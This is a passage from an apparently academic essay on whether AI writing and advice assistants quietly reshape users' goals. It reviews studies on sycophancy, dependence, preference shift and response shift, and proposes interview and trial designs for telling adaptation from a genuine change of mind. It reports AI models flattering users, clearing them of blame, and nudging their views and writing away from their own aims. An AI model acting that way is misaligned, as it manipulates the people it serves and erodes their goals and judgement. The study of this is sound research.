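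This may not show that users' approval eventually falls when they are harmed, because the researchers recognised many of these cases by the regret users expressed, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Distorted beliefs are more worrying. Users who had adopted them, and who sometimes ended relationships because of them, still gave above-average approval, presumably because most had not realised anything was wrong. If Ana gave up without recognising it, she would resemble these users more than the ones who expressed regret.

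The ratings have other limits. Each applies to a whole conversation, and only some users give one. Users also didn't rate alternative replies to the same message, so we can't tell whether they liked having a judgement made for them or whether people who ask for one are just easier to please.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

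The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. People rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a similar experiment with invented conflicts, these last two differences were 62% and 28%.

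Wanting to make up with someone is a goal, and people gave higher ratings to the conversation that left them wanting this less. This resembles Ana's pattern within a single sitting. But Cheng and colleagues compared two groups after the conversation, so they did not observe anyone's wish getting weaker. Part of the difference may also come from the other model, whose replies to the invented conflicts matched the judgment of the people who had found the user wrong. Those replies challenged the user as well as withholding praise. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Among 1,099 people discussing conflicts, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

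In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants each had a short conversation with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

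When the same researchers asked 228 people what they hoped to get from a conversation about a personal problem, respondents valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Different people later chose between assistants, so the results do not show that people want from an assistant what they would not endorse wanting. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant might have stood by their choice after thinking it over, perhaps because they already had plenty of advice.

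#### Whether training passes the preference on

Developers often train an assistant using scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. If users approve of assistants that take over their judgements, the preference model might learn to reward this behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the model to pick the best reply from larger and larger samples of these. If the model favoured replies that took over the user's judgement, their share of its picks should have risen as the samples grew, but it hardly changed in either direction.

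This is milder than the users' own ratings might suggest. It also differs from what Williams and colleagues found when they trained a small model directly on the ratings of simulated users. But the preference model did not correct the users' taste. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes graded similar-looking replies differently. The test also covered only single replies, so it can't show whether training rewards an assistant whose drafts gradually discourage someone from writing.

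### Whether approval grows with use

Ana's ratings rose for months. Some trials have found rising approval too, but mostly over a few days.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had a summary of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. As the days passed, people in all three groups found the model more useful and competent and felt closer to it. Personalisation made no difference to any of this. The researchers note that people often assume personalisation strongly influences users.

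Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about something possibly unwise that they were doing or considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood throughout, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards. Of these measures, only feeling understood rose during the trial, while the others stayed level or fell slightly. Feeling understood also rose with the neutral assistant, though more slowly, and neither assistant retained information between conversations.

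In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and it fell fastest among those whose model acted like a friend. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

It is unclear why the two trials disagree about feeling understood. Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the model and believing it was aware of one's thoughts, so they may have measured something slightly different. They also used a different model and had some participants discuss British politics. Friendliness also differs from agreement, since a model can be warm while telling people they are wrong.

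Most ratings in these trials levelled off or declined within weeks, so a long, steady rise like Ana's looks less common than one might expect. The main exception was in the four-week trial, where people slowly warmed to the distant versions of the model. An assistant that drafts office reports may be more like those versions than like a companion.

*Ana's two trends need not go together, either.* *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Participants kept exercising whether or not the chatbot was empathetic, though they may have lost interest in its suggestions over time. Their goal seems to have outlasted their enthusiasm for the chatbot, whereas Ana's ambition faded while her approval grew. One difference is that an assistant can write Ana's report for her but can't exercise for its users.

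### Wanting an assistant without liking it more

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues used participants' sadness at the end of a conversation as a proxy for wanting the model. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model.

Over time, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. This is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that 68% of all participants wanted the model more and 41% liked it less. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of dependence, because friendly versions of the model produced more of these cases than distant ones. When people also used the model to discuss emotional matters, there was about one extra case for every 11 users.

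Besides collecting ratings, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to do this as people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. After a month, the friendly versions had not improved emotional or social health compared with the distant ones. People who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

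None of this shows whether people endorsed wanting the model. Two participants might both be sad to stop, even if one is pleased to have found such good company and the other is embarrassed about being sad. Frankfurt's three addicts, who have the same craving but different attitudes to it, would all get the same score.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who felt dependent on AI chatbots with others who did not, and found that existing dependence scales matched these feelings poorly. How often people used a chatbot and how much their use had grown seemed more informative than how long each session lasted. Feeling dependent was also linked to using chatbots to improve one's abilities. People who want to improve may rely on the assistant more, or they may be quicker to notice that they rely on it. Asking people to recall their past use can't show which explanation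 is right.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. Those who used a chatbot for companionship at the start later used it more intensively. However, people may turn to a chatbot because their social lives are already shrinking. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to assistants, the sycophantic assistant did not reduce the time people spent with others.

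### Whom people would rather talk to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an assistant can change what people want. In a trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could choose both.

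| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Here the same people answered the same question about their preferences a month apart, and the answers changed only for those who could talk about personal matters. Using an assistant every day was not enough to change them. Ana's report writing belongs in the bottom row of the table, so we have no reason to think it would change whom she confides in. The table can't show whether it would change what she wants from her writing.

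The sample may also bias the results in the assistant's favor. More than 2,500 people enrolled, but the researchers excluded many who missed tasks or hardly used the chatbot. Anyone who grew tired of it and stopped would be missing from the results.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that help explain such shifts. Participants said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The AI got better ratings than the human only from people who had preferred it beforehand. But whatever their initial preference, talking to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI for the future. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% did so, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

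This looks rather like Elster's labourer, who prefers the farm or the city depending on where he lives. Resignation is an unlikely explanation after five minutes, though, and there is some evidence of learning. People who had wanted a human and got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. But each person tried only one partner, so they still had to guess what the other would have been like.

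In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants rated each week how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so the preference for friends and family doesn't seem to weaken gradually.

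#### A raised standard or resignation

The same trial produced the small drop in satisfaction with real social life mentioned earlier (5.51 with the sycophantic assistant against 5.70 with the neutral one). People with the sycophantic assistant did not feel significantly less understood by others. Both groups felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically explained about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the assistant did not explain it on its own.

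In an earlier part of the same research, 391 people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not for information, after one conversation about a personal problem. Emotional support and validation are the kinds of support people most want from those close to them, which may be where the comparison comes from. In the experiment on how much effort people expect being understood to take, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough.

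These results fit a raised standard better than resignation. Someone who had given up on being understood by friends would want less from them and should become more content with what they offer, but these people became less content. The evidence is modest, since the difference is about a fifth of a point on a measure that the researchers had planned as exploratory. They also randomly assigned the assistants but not the gap in feeling understood, so something else may have produced both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction. Three weeks may also be too short for resignation to develop. People disappointed in their friends in the first month could stop expecting much from them by the sixth month, and their satisfaction would then recover.

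The trial also found no evidence that the sycophantic assistant, compared with the neutral one, made people less humble about their opinions, made them more inclined to think themselves better than average, or changed their emotional well-being.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people who discussed relationships with a model for five days became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But those whose model had a profile based on a questionnaire stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that using personal data may make a model seem more like a machine and less like a replacement for a person. Every participant used a model, so we don't know how the answers of people without one would have changed.

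They also asked participants whether they regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. Few other questions in these trials call for a judgment in hindsight. Regret was about the same whether or not the model had information about the user. But participants answered the question only once, at the end, and it did not cover their goals.

### Writers and the text they hand in

The writers studied by Abdulhai and colleagues resemble Ana most closely, because those who relied heavily on a model produced essays that sounded less like them but were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. They also reported struggling just as much, which makes it harder to explain their satisfaction as relief. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, gave much the same answers as people without a model, so the difference seems to come from having the model write the text.

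Asking only for corrections may not be a safe compromise, though. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays that students had written in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions. Someone who limits a model to corrections to protect her own argument might therefore still lose part of it.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured how strongly 176 people felt that what they wrote was theirs. Everyone wrote an email alone, a proposal with an AI suggesting the next sentence, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. On a 7-point scale, their sense of ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The assisted work also felt about 0.9 points less demanding. Nearly a third of the words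 in the assisted texts came from the AI.

Each kind of help came with a different task, so the tasks may explain some of the drop. People might care less about a proposal for a product feature than about an email. This seems less likely for the cover letter, which is about the writer.

The researchers had also asked a random half of the participants for a writing sample and told the AI to imitate it. These people felt about 0.43 points more ownership of their texts, yet took about 5 percentage points more of the wording from the AI. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the balance of human and AI text affects ownership, and found that getting people to write longer prompts can increase ownership. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a good imitation can make up for writing less of the text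 oneself.

Suppose Ana's assistant learned her style from her old drafts. In June she might then say that she had found her voice, and rank it first again. But in January she wanted to learn to argue in her own voice, not just to have essays that sounded like her. The assistant would have given her those essays, and her sense of ownership could recover completely without her getting any closer to learning to argue that way.

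### Which parts of Ana's change anyone has seen

Researchers have observed several pieces of Ana's story, but in different people and over different periods.

| Study | Followed the same people for | Contentment | Goals or preferences | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Only what the transcript revealed | Only regret that users mentioned |
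| Cheng and colleagues | One session | Yes | Wish to repair a conflict, asked once | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | One essay | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three short texts | Ownership and effort instead | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Yes, daily | Comfort asking for advice, before and after | Regret, asked once |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Yes, every session | Where to seek advice, weekly | No |
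| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes, daily | Wanting the model, weekly | No |
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | Not reported for the month | Whom to talk to, before and after | No |

Some writers are content with a text that doesn't sound like them. People can approve more of an assistant that leaves them less willing to do something worthwhile. A month of personal conversations can move people's preferences toward an AI. Writers may also lose confidence while working with a model, which Park and colleagues found over the course of a single essay.

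Nobody has reported how users ranked their goals before and after months of using an assistant, or asked whether they endorsed the new ranking. It is also unknown whether the users who become more satisfied are the ones whose earlier goals come to matter less to them. If a third of users became more satisfied and a third dropped an old goal, the averages would be the same whether the two groups were identical or had no one in common.

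The trials are also short compared with Ana's story. If she had joined a four-week trial at the start of January, it would have ended by early February, when she still wanted to write in her own voice in both histories.

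## Tests that question the user

Ana's ratings and rankings fit both of her histories equally well, so someone could also ask her what she wanted before she began and why, how she thinks her goals changed, and what she now thinks of her old drafts. She wouldn't have to change how she uses the assistant. Her answers would help only if people who gave up tend to answer differently from people who changed their minds, so it matters how well people remember and explain themselves.

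### A dated record of goals and reasons

Before she first uses the assistant, Ana lists her goals for her writing and divides 100 points among them. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar procedure in which patients name the five areas of life most relevant to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. For each goal, Ana also writes down why she wants it, what would persuade her to drop it, and how confident she is, from 1 to 7, that she could achieve it alone. She repeats this every month without looking at her earlier entries.

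Suppose her own voice loses points at the same rate in both histories.

| | January | February | March | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for her own voice, in both histories | 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Confidence, if she changed her mind | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Confidence, if she gave up | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If she gave up, her confidence falls before her rating of the goal does. Her written reasons may be more informative. Say she wrote in January that she wanted colleagues to recognise her in her reports, and that she would drop this goal if they turned out not to care. If she has since found that they don't care, she dropped it for a reason she had accepted in advance. If her January reasons still seem right to her and she has found nothing that counts against them, but she cares less about the goal anyway, she is more likely to have adapted.

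The record can mislead in several ways. Someone who changes her mind may also stop practising and lose confidence, though we would expect this to happen after the change of mind. Ana's January entry may also be incomplete. If she realised only in March that she had taken the ideal over from a teacher, she could not have listed this in January, so a new reason is not necessarily an invented one. Sébille and colleagues also point out that when someone divides 100 points among her goals, one goal can gain points only if others lose some. If Ana cares about her four goals in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, with her voice first and speed last, her voice gets 40 points. If a new manager makes speed matter six times as much, her voice drops to 27 points, although she cares about it as much as ever. She should therefore also rate each goal separately.

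Ana needs a written record because people often misremember their earlier answers in ways that fit the present. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, gives the example of someone who rates their productivity 8 out of 10 and later recalls it as 6, close to their current 6.5. People remembered more reliably whether their ratings had gone up or down. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Harris voters remembered being more optimistic before the election than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. The researchers suggest that such memories help people make sense of how they feel now. If Ana is content in June, she might remember her old ambition as a passing enthusiasm.

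### Telling her how the change came about

In a disclosure interview, an interviewer tells Ana how her goals probably changed and asks her to rank them again. Colburn's argument makes this a natural test, because a covert influence cannot keep explaining a preference once the person knows about it. The interviewer might tell Ana that she tried to write alone nine times before March and never afterwards, and that her confidence fell before her ranking changed. Several weeks later, the interviewer asks the same questions without repeating the account.

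| Her ranking at once | Her ranking weeks later | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first, for reasons she can give | The same | She now endorses the ranking, however it began |
| Her own voice first | The same | She had adapted, and rejects the result |
| Her own voice first | Speed first | She was embarrassed or polite at first, or has become discouraged again |
| Speed first | Her own voice first | She needed time to think |

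Ana may believe the interviewer's account even if it is wrong. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed Swedish voters on political issues, secretly altered their answers to put them in the opposite camp, and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants noticed at most 22% of the alterations, and 92% of participants endorsed the altered overall score. If people can defend political views they never expressed, Ana could probably be persuaded that she had given up. It would be safer to describe both histories and ask what she remembers that fits each. Researchers should also ask some users again without telling them anything, to see how many would have changed their answers anyway.

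The opposite danger is that the disclosure has no effect. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 669 people write a paragraph giving a political opinion, then let them edit a version written by an AI. Some saw a warning, for example that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, people edited the AI's version 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 58% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

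Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people prefer the AI's text. That may be right, but the warning described only what AI tends to do, so a writer could easily think her own paragraph was an exception.

Warnings also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. As in the earlier experiment, people's own views on social issues moved toward the writing assistant's slant. The issues included the death penalty and standardised testing (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias beforehand or told them afterwards, and "nothing helped". So if Ana keeps her ranking after hearing only that assistants can influence people, we have learned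 very little, because she may endorse the ranking or she may not have connected the warning with herself.

More specific information can work better, at least for recent and simple judgements. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate faces and then showed them their ratings, with some altered by three points. People missed about 41% of the alterations. Once they knew that the researchers had altered some ratings, they gave the altered rating as their own in only 3% of trials. But they could go back to an answer they had given shortly before, whereas Ana would have to reconsider a preference she had acted on for months. The interviewer should therefore give her details of her own drafts and dates, and ask again later.

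### Asking for her reasons

An interviewer can also ask Ana why her own voice matters less to her than it did in January. If she says that her colleagues skip the personal parts of her reports and act on the plain ones, she has learned something about the goal itself, which suggests that she changed her mind. If she says only that she would never manage to write in her own voice, she has explained why she stopped trying, and adaptation is more likely. The interviewer could then ask whether she would want to write that way if it were as easy as using the assistant.

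Some answers fall in between. If Ana says she would rather spend her evenings with friends than on practice, she is talking about difficulty, but she may also be making a considered trade-off.

The fox would do well on a careless version of this test, because he says the grapes are sour, not that he can't reach them. His reason is suspect because he has never tasted them. The interviewer should therefore ask Ana how and when she found out that her colleagues prefer plain reports. An answer she can support with a particular report and what people did with it counts for more than a general remark that personal writing is childish.

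But people sometimes invent reasons without knowing it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means answering a question about oneself without knowing the answer or intending to deceive anyone. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but when they gave reasons for their choices, they did not mention its position.

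More recent evidence suggests that people have greater self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films. People also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they probably weren't just inferring the weights from those choices.

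Some people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. Unlike the stockings, though, the homes differed in ways that people cared about and could describe. There was no good reason to choose any pair of stockings, so people who looked for a reason could only find a bad one.

This suggests Ana can probably report how much speed matters when she decides whether to use a draft. She may know much less about why it came to matter more over six months. Morris and colleagues asked about the weights in people's choices, not about where those weights came from. The reasons Ana gives are better evidence of why she keeps her ranking than of how she came to it.

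Ana's confidence in each reason may also help. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, secretly altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina, much as Hall and colleagues had done in Sweden. People were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. But hesitation is weak evidence, because Ana might also be unsure of a true reason she has never put into words.

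Someone who is good at inventing reasons will do well in both the request for reasons and the disclosure interview, so the two tests can go wrong together. Suppose that if Ana gives a reason she has learned, the odds that she changed her mind triple, and that if she keeps her ranking after the disclosure, they also triple. The two results together would raise the odds ninefold if they were independent, but since they aren't, the true figure may be little more than three.

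### Whether a 6 still means the same

Ana may also have changed what she means by her ratings, which is called scale shift or, among health researchers, response shift. They became interested in it partly because people with life-threatening illnesses often report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) describe three forms of it in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

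| Form | What changes | Example in a patient | Example in Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard behind the numbers | After agonising kidney pain, someone rates an unchanged backache 3 instead of 5 | A 6 used to mean "as good as my favourite essayists" and now means "good enough to send" |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part counts | After a disabling car crash, relationships count for more and physical ability for less | Speed counts for more and her own voice for less |
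| Reconceptualisation | What the thing includes | After depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health | Good writing no longer includes sounding like its author |

#### Looking back with today's standard

The usual way to look for recalibration is the then-test, in which people rate their present state, then look back and rate their earlier state again. It came out of education research in 1979. People in a programme meant to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that it had helped. George Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants had begun to judge themselves more strictly, and asked them to rate their earlier selves again by the new standard.

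*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates the idea with a patient, Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. If he remembers the earlier pain correctly, his pain has fallen by 1 point by his present standard, instead of 3.

The then-test relies heavily on memory because it asks people to rate their earlier state in retrospect. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering questions before radiotherapy, after it, and when looking back on their condition before it. Patients looking back described the same period and condition as they had the first time in only 60 of 162 answers. The then-test also assumes that people use one standard to rate their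 current and earlier states at the end, but patients changed their standard of comparison between those two ratings more often than between the ratings before and after treatment (83 times against 70). The researchers applied strict criteria, so some of these mismatches may be harmless. People who expect a course to improve their skills may also remember having been worse than they were.

Ana has an advantage over Bill, because her January drafts still exist. Suppose she rated them 4 in January, and in June she rates her new drafts 6. Someone then removes the dates, mixes the two sets, and asks her to rate them all. She gives the January drafts 6 as well.

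- Rise in her original ratings: 6 − 4 = 2
- Difference between the drafts by her June standard: 6 − 6 = 0
- Change in her rating of the same January drafts: 6 − 4 = 2

The whole 2-point rise comes from a change in her standard, and the newer drafts are no better than the old ones. If she had given the January drafts a 4 again, the newer drafts would be better by the same standard, and that improvement could explain her greater satisfaction without any change in her goals.

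Blind re-rating is better than relying on memory because Ana judges the same text twice and doesn't know which drafts she is supposed to have outgrown. She may still recognise some of them, so short passages on routine subjects would work best. Other people could also rate the drafts blind, as readers did for Röttger and colleagues, but they could only judge whether the drafts had become clearer, not whether they had become what Ana wanted.

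Rating qualities separately can help show which form a user's shift in preferences took. Suppose that in January she gave a draft 2 for voice and 7 for polish, and voice made up 60% of her overall rating, which was therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4. If she gives the draft the same two marks in June but voice now makes up only 20%, reprioritisation has raised her overall rating to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. If she instead gives it a higher mark for voice, she has become more lenient or changed what she means by "voice", and the interviewer would have to ask which.

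#### Fixed examples for comparison

Researchers can also use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The vignettes stay the same, so if someone later rates one differently, their standard may have changed. For Ana, the vignettes could be three short reports by strangers, which she rates in January and again in June.

Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* with 100 patients, 93 of whom rated the same 16 vignettes again after three to six months. Many individual ratings changed, but they went up about as often as down. Agreement between a patient's two ratings was fair at best. Three researchers also compared some of the patients' spoken explanations, but could not agree on criteria for deciding whether the reasoning had changed. Sometimes a patient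 had just mentioned a different detail of the same vignette. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* found only small changes when patients rated vignettes again, perhaps because each vignette covered several aspects of health.

The results of Topp and colleagues are a reason for caution about blind re-rating too, since Ana might give the same draft a 4 one day and a 6 the next for no particular reason. She should rate several January drafts, on at least two days. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a then-test study of knee surgery patients, ignored shifts smaller than a tenth of the scale to allow for faulty memory. A tenth of Ana's scale, which runs from 1 to 7, would be 0.6 points.

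Real shifts are usually much smaller than hers. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found some scale shift in 87% of them, but in only 16% of the individual effects tested. The median shift in then-test studies was 0.22 standard deviations, which would be about a fifth of a point if users' ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point. These shifts are averages over groups, so a few people's standards could have changed a great deal.

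#### A new standard can be a good one

Vanier and colleagues' list of possible causes of scale shift includes both adaptive preference formation and transformative learning, in which people revise their basic view of the world. Finding a shift in Ana's ratings therefore doesn't show which of the two she went through. If she decided in March that reports don't need a personal voice, she should now rate her January drafts higher, because she no longer marks them down for lacking one.

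Patients' accounts show how different such shifts can be. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview studies, including one of people who had received stem cell transplants. More than half said that different things now mattered to their quality of life. Many cared less about money or a tidy house and more about family and friends, and they may well stand by that change. Some also called their quality of life good "considering what they'd been through", which sounds more like lower expectations. Ana has probably adapted if she explains her 6 by saying that the draft is good considering that she can't write, but she may have changed her mind if she says that it gives her colleagues the information they need.

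### Who should ask

The assistant is a poor choice of interviewer, partly because its suggestions could replace Ana's own memories. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an assistant that suggested opinionated text as they typed. The writers shifted from finding ideas in their own memory to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. If the assistant asks Ana why her goals changed and suggests that clear prose suits her busy colleagues, she may judge whether that sounds right instead of trying to remember what happened in February.

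The assistant shouldn't keep the only copy of her record either. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's earlier answers and later asked the same questions again. When people had missed the alteration, 68% of their new answers had moved toward the altered version. They changed only 19% of the answers that nobody had altered. An assistant that summarised Ana's January goals inaccurately could change what she believes she wanted, even if nobody meant to deceive her. She should keep the original in her own words and see it only after she has answered.

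A person can steer Ana's answers too. She might praise speed to her manager and a personal voice to her old teacher. The interviewers in the radiotherapy study had no part in the patients' care, and the best interviewer for Ana would likewise have no stake in how she writes. The interviewer should ask open questions, let her answer in her own words, and not know her earlier ratings until she has finished answering.

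## Tests that change the user's options

Ana can answer sincerely in an interview and still be wrong about why her goals changed. A researcher can rely less on her explanation by changing what she is able to do and then asking about her goals again, which deliberately applies Elster's test of reversibility. If she stopped wanting a voice of her own because it seemed out of reach, she should want it again once she can achieve it. But if she stopped because her colleagues prefer plain reports, learning to write well alone won't change their preference, so she should keep her new ranking of goals.

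The Ana who gave up needs help to regain the skill, and taking the assistant away would not be enough. She thinks she cannot write well, and a month of writing alone may convince her that she was right. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

A pause could also change Ana's goals for a bad reason. Elster says that when the available options change, people who have adapted may either be freed from their adaptation or adapt again to the new options. Without the assistant, Ana can no longer have speed, and she might persuade herself that speed never mattered. Her own voice would then rise in her ranking by the same process that lowered it. To detect this, researchers have to ask about her goals again after the familiar assistant returns.

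### A trial with three groups

Suppose 600 people who write for work join a trial in January, before they start using an assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that people who have not used AI are becoming scarce, so the trial may have to accept people who have used it before but not for this kind of writing. Each participant divides a total weight of 1 among their goals, rates each goal separately, and says whether they stand behind it. They then use the same assistant for six months.

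In July the researchers randomly assign them to three groups for three months:

- One group continues with the familiar assistant.
- Another pauses and writes without any assistant.
- The remaining group uses several assistants with contrasting styles, and gets weekly help from a writing tutor and time at work to practise. One assistant might write plain drafts, another combative ones, and another might only comment on what the user has written.

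Everyone then has the familiar assistant back for three more months. The researchers ask about goals every month throughout.

Users need weeks to try the contrasting styles. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three assistants, participants had exchanged only three messages with each. Such a short trial can show which style people find pleasant at once, but it is poor evidence of what they would want after learning to work with the others.

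By spending three months helping Ana find her voice, the tutor also suggests to her that a voice is worth having, and this alone could change her preference. To test for this, the researchers could have the tutor teach half of this group something else, such as how to structure a report. If those people come to care about their own voice just as much, regained skill does not explain the change.

### What each explanation predicts

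The table covers people who came to put less weight on their own voice in the first six months. All five explanations predict that this weight will stay low in those who continue as before. Within a column, entries with the same letter stand for the same predicted change in weight.

| Explanation | During the pause | With several styles and help | After the familiar assistant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
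| Adaptation | Rises a little (A) | Rises a lot | Stays up in people who now know they can write alone |
| Learning | Stays low (B) | Stays low (C) | Stays low (D) |
| Habit | Rises a little (A) | Rises a little (E) | Slips back over several weeks |
| Dependence | Stays low (B), with a strong urge to use the assistant | Stays low (C), with a strong urge to use the familiar one | Stays low (D), and heavy use resumes at once |
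| Raised standard of comparison | Rises a lot | Rises a little (E) | Drops back within days |

Comparing the groups helps to distinguish adaptation from habit, which look alike during a pause. A habit should weaken away from the familiar style, so both groups should change by about the same amount. Adaptation should weaken most in people who discover that they can write well. If people's standards have risen, the groups should change by different amounts, because the pause removes the smooth drafts that made people's own prose look clumsy, while the group with several styles still sees some of them.

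The researchers cannot tell learning from dependence by weights alone, so they also need to record urges and use. They could adapt the method in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which 11 South Korean knowledge workers who depended on language models tried to do without them for four working days and could open an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. If Ana has learned that speed suits her job, she may miss the assistant when a deadline is close, whereas if she is dependent, she may want it even when she has plenty of time and expects little from it.

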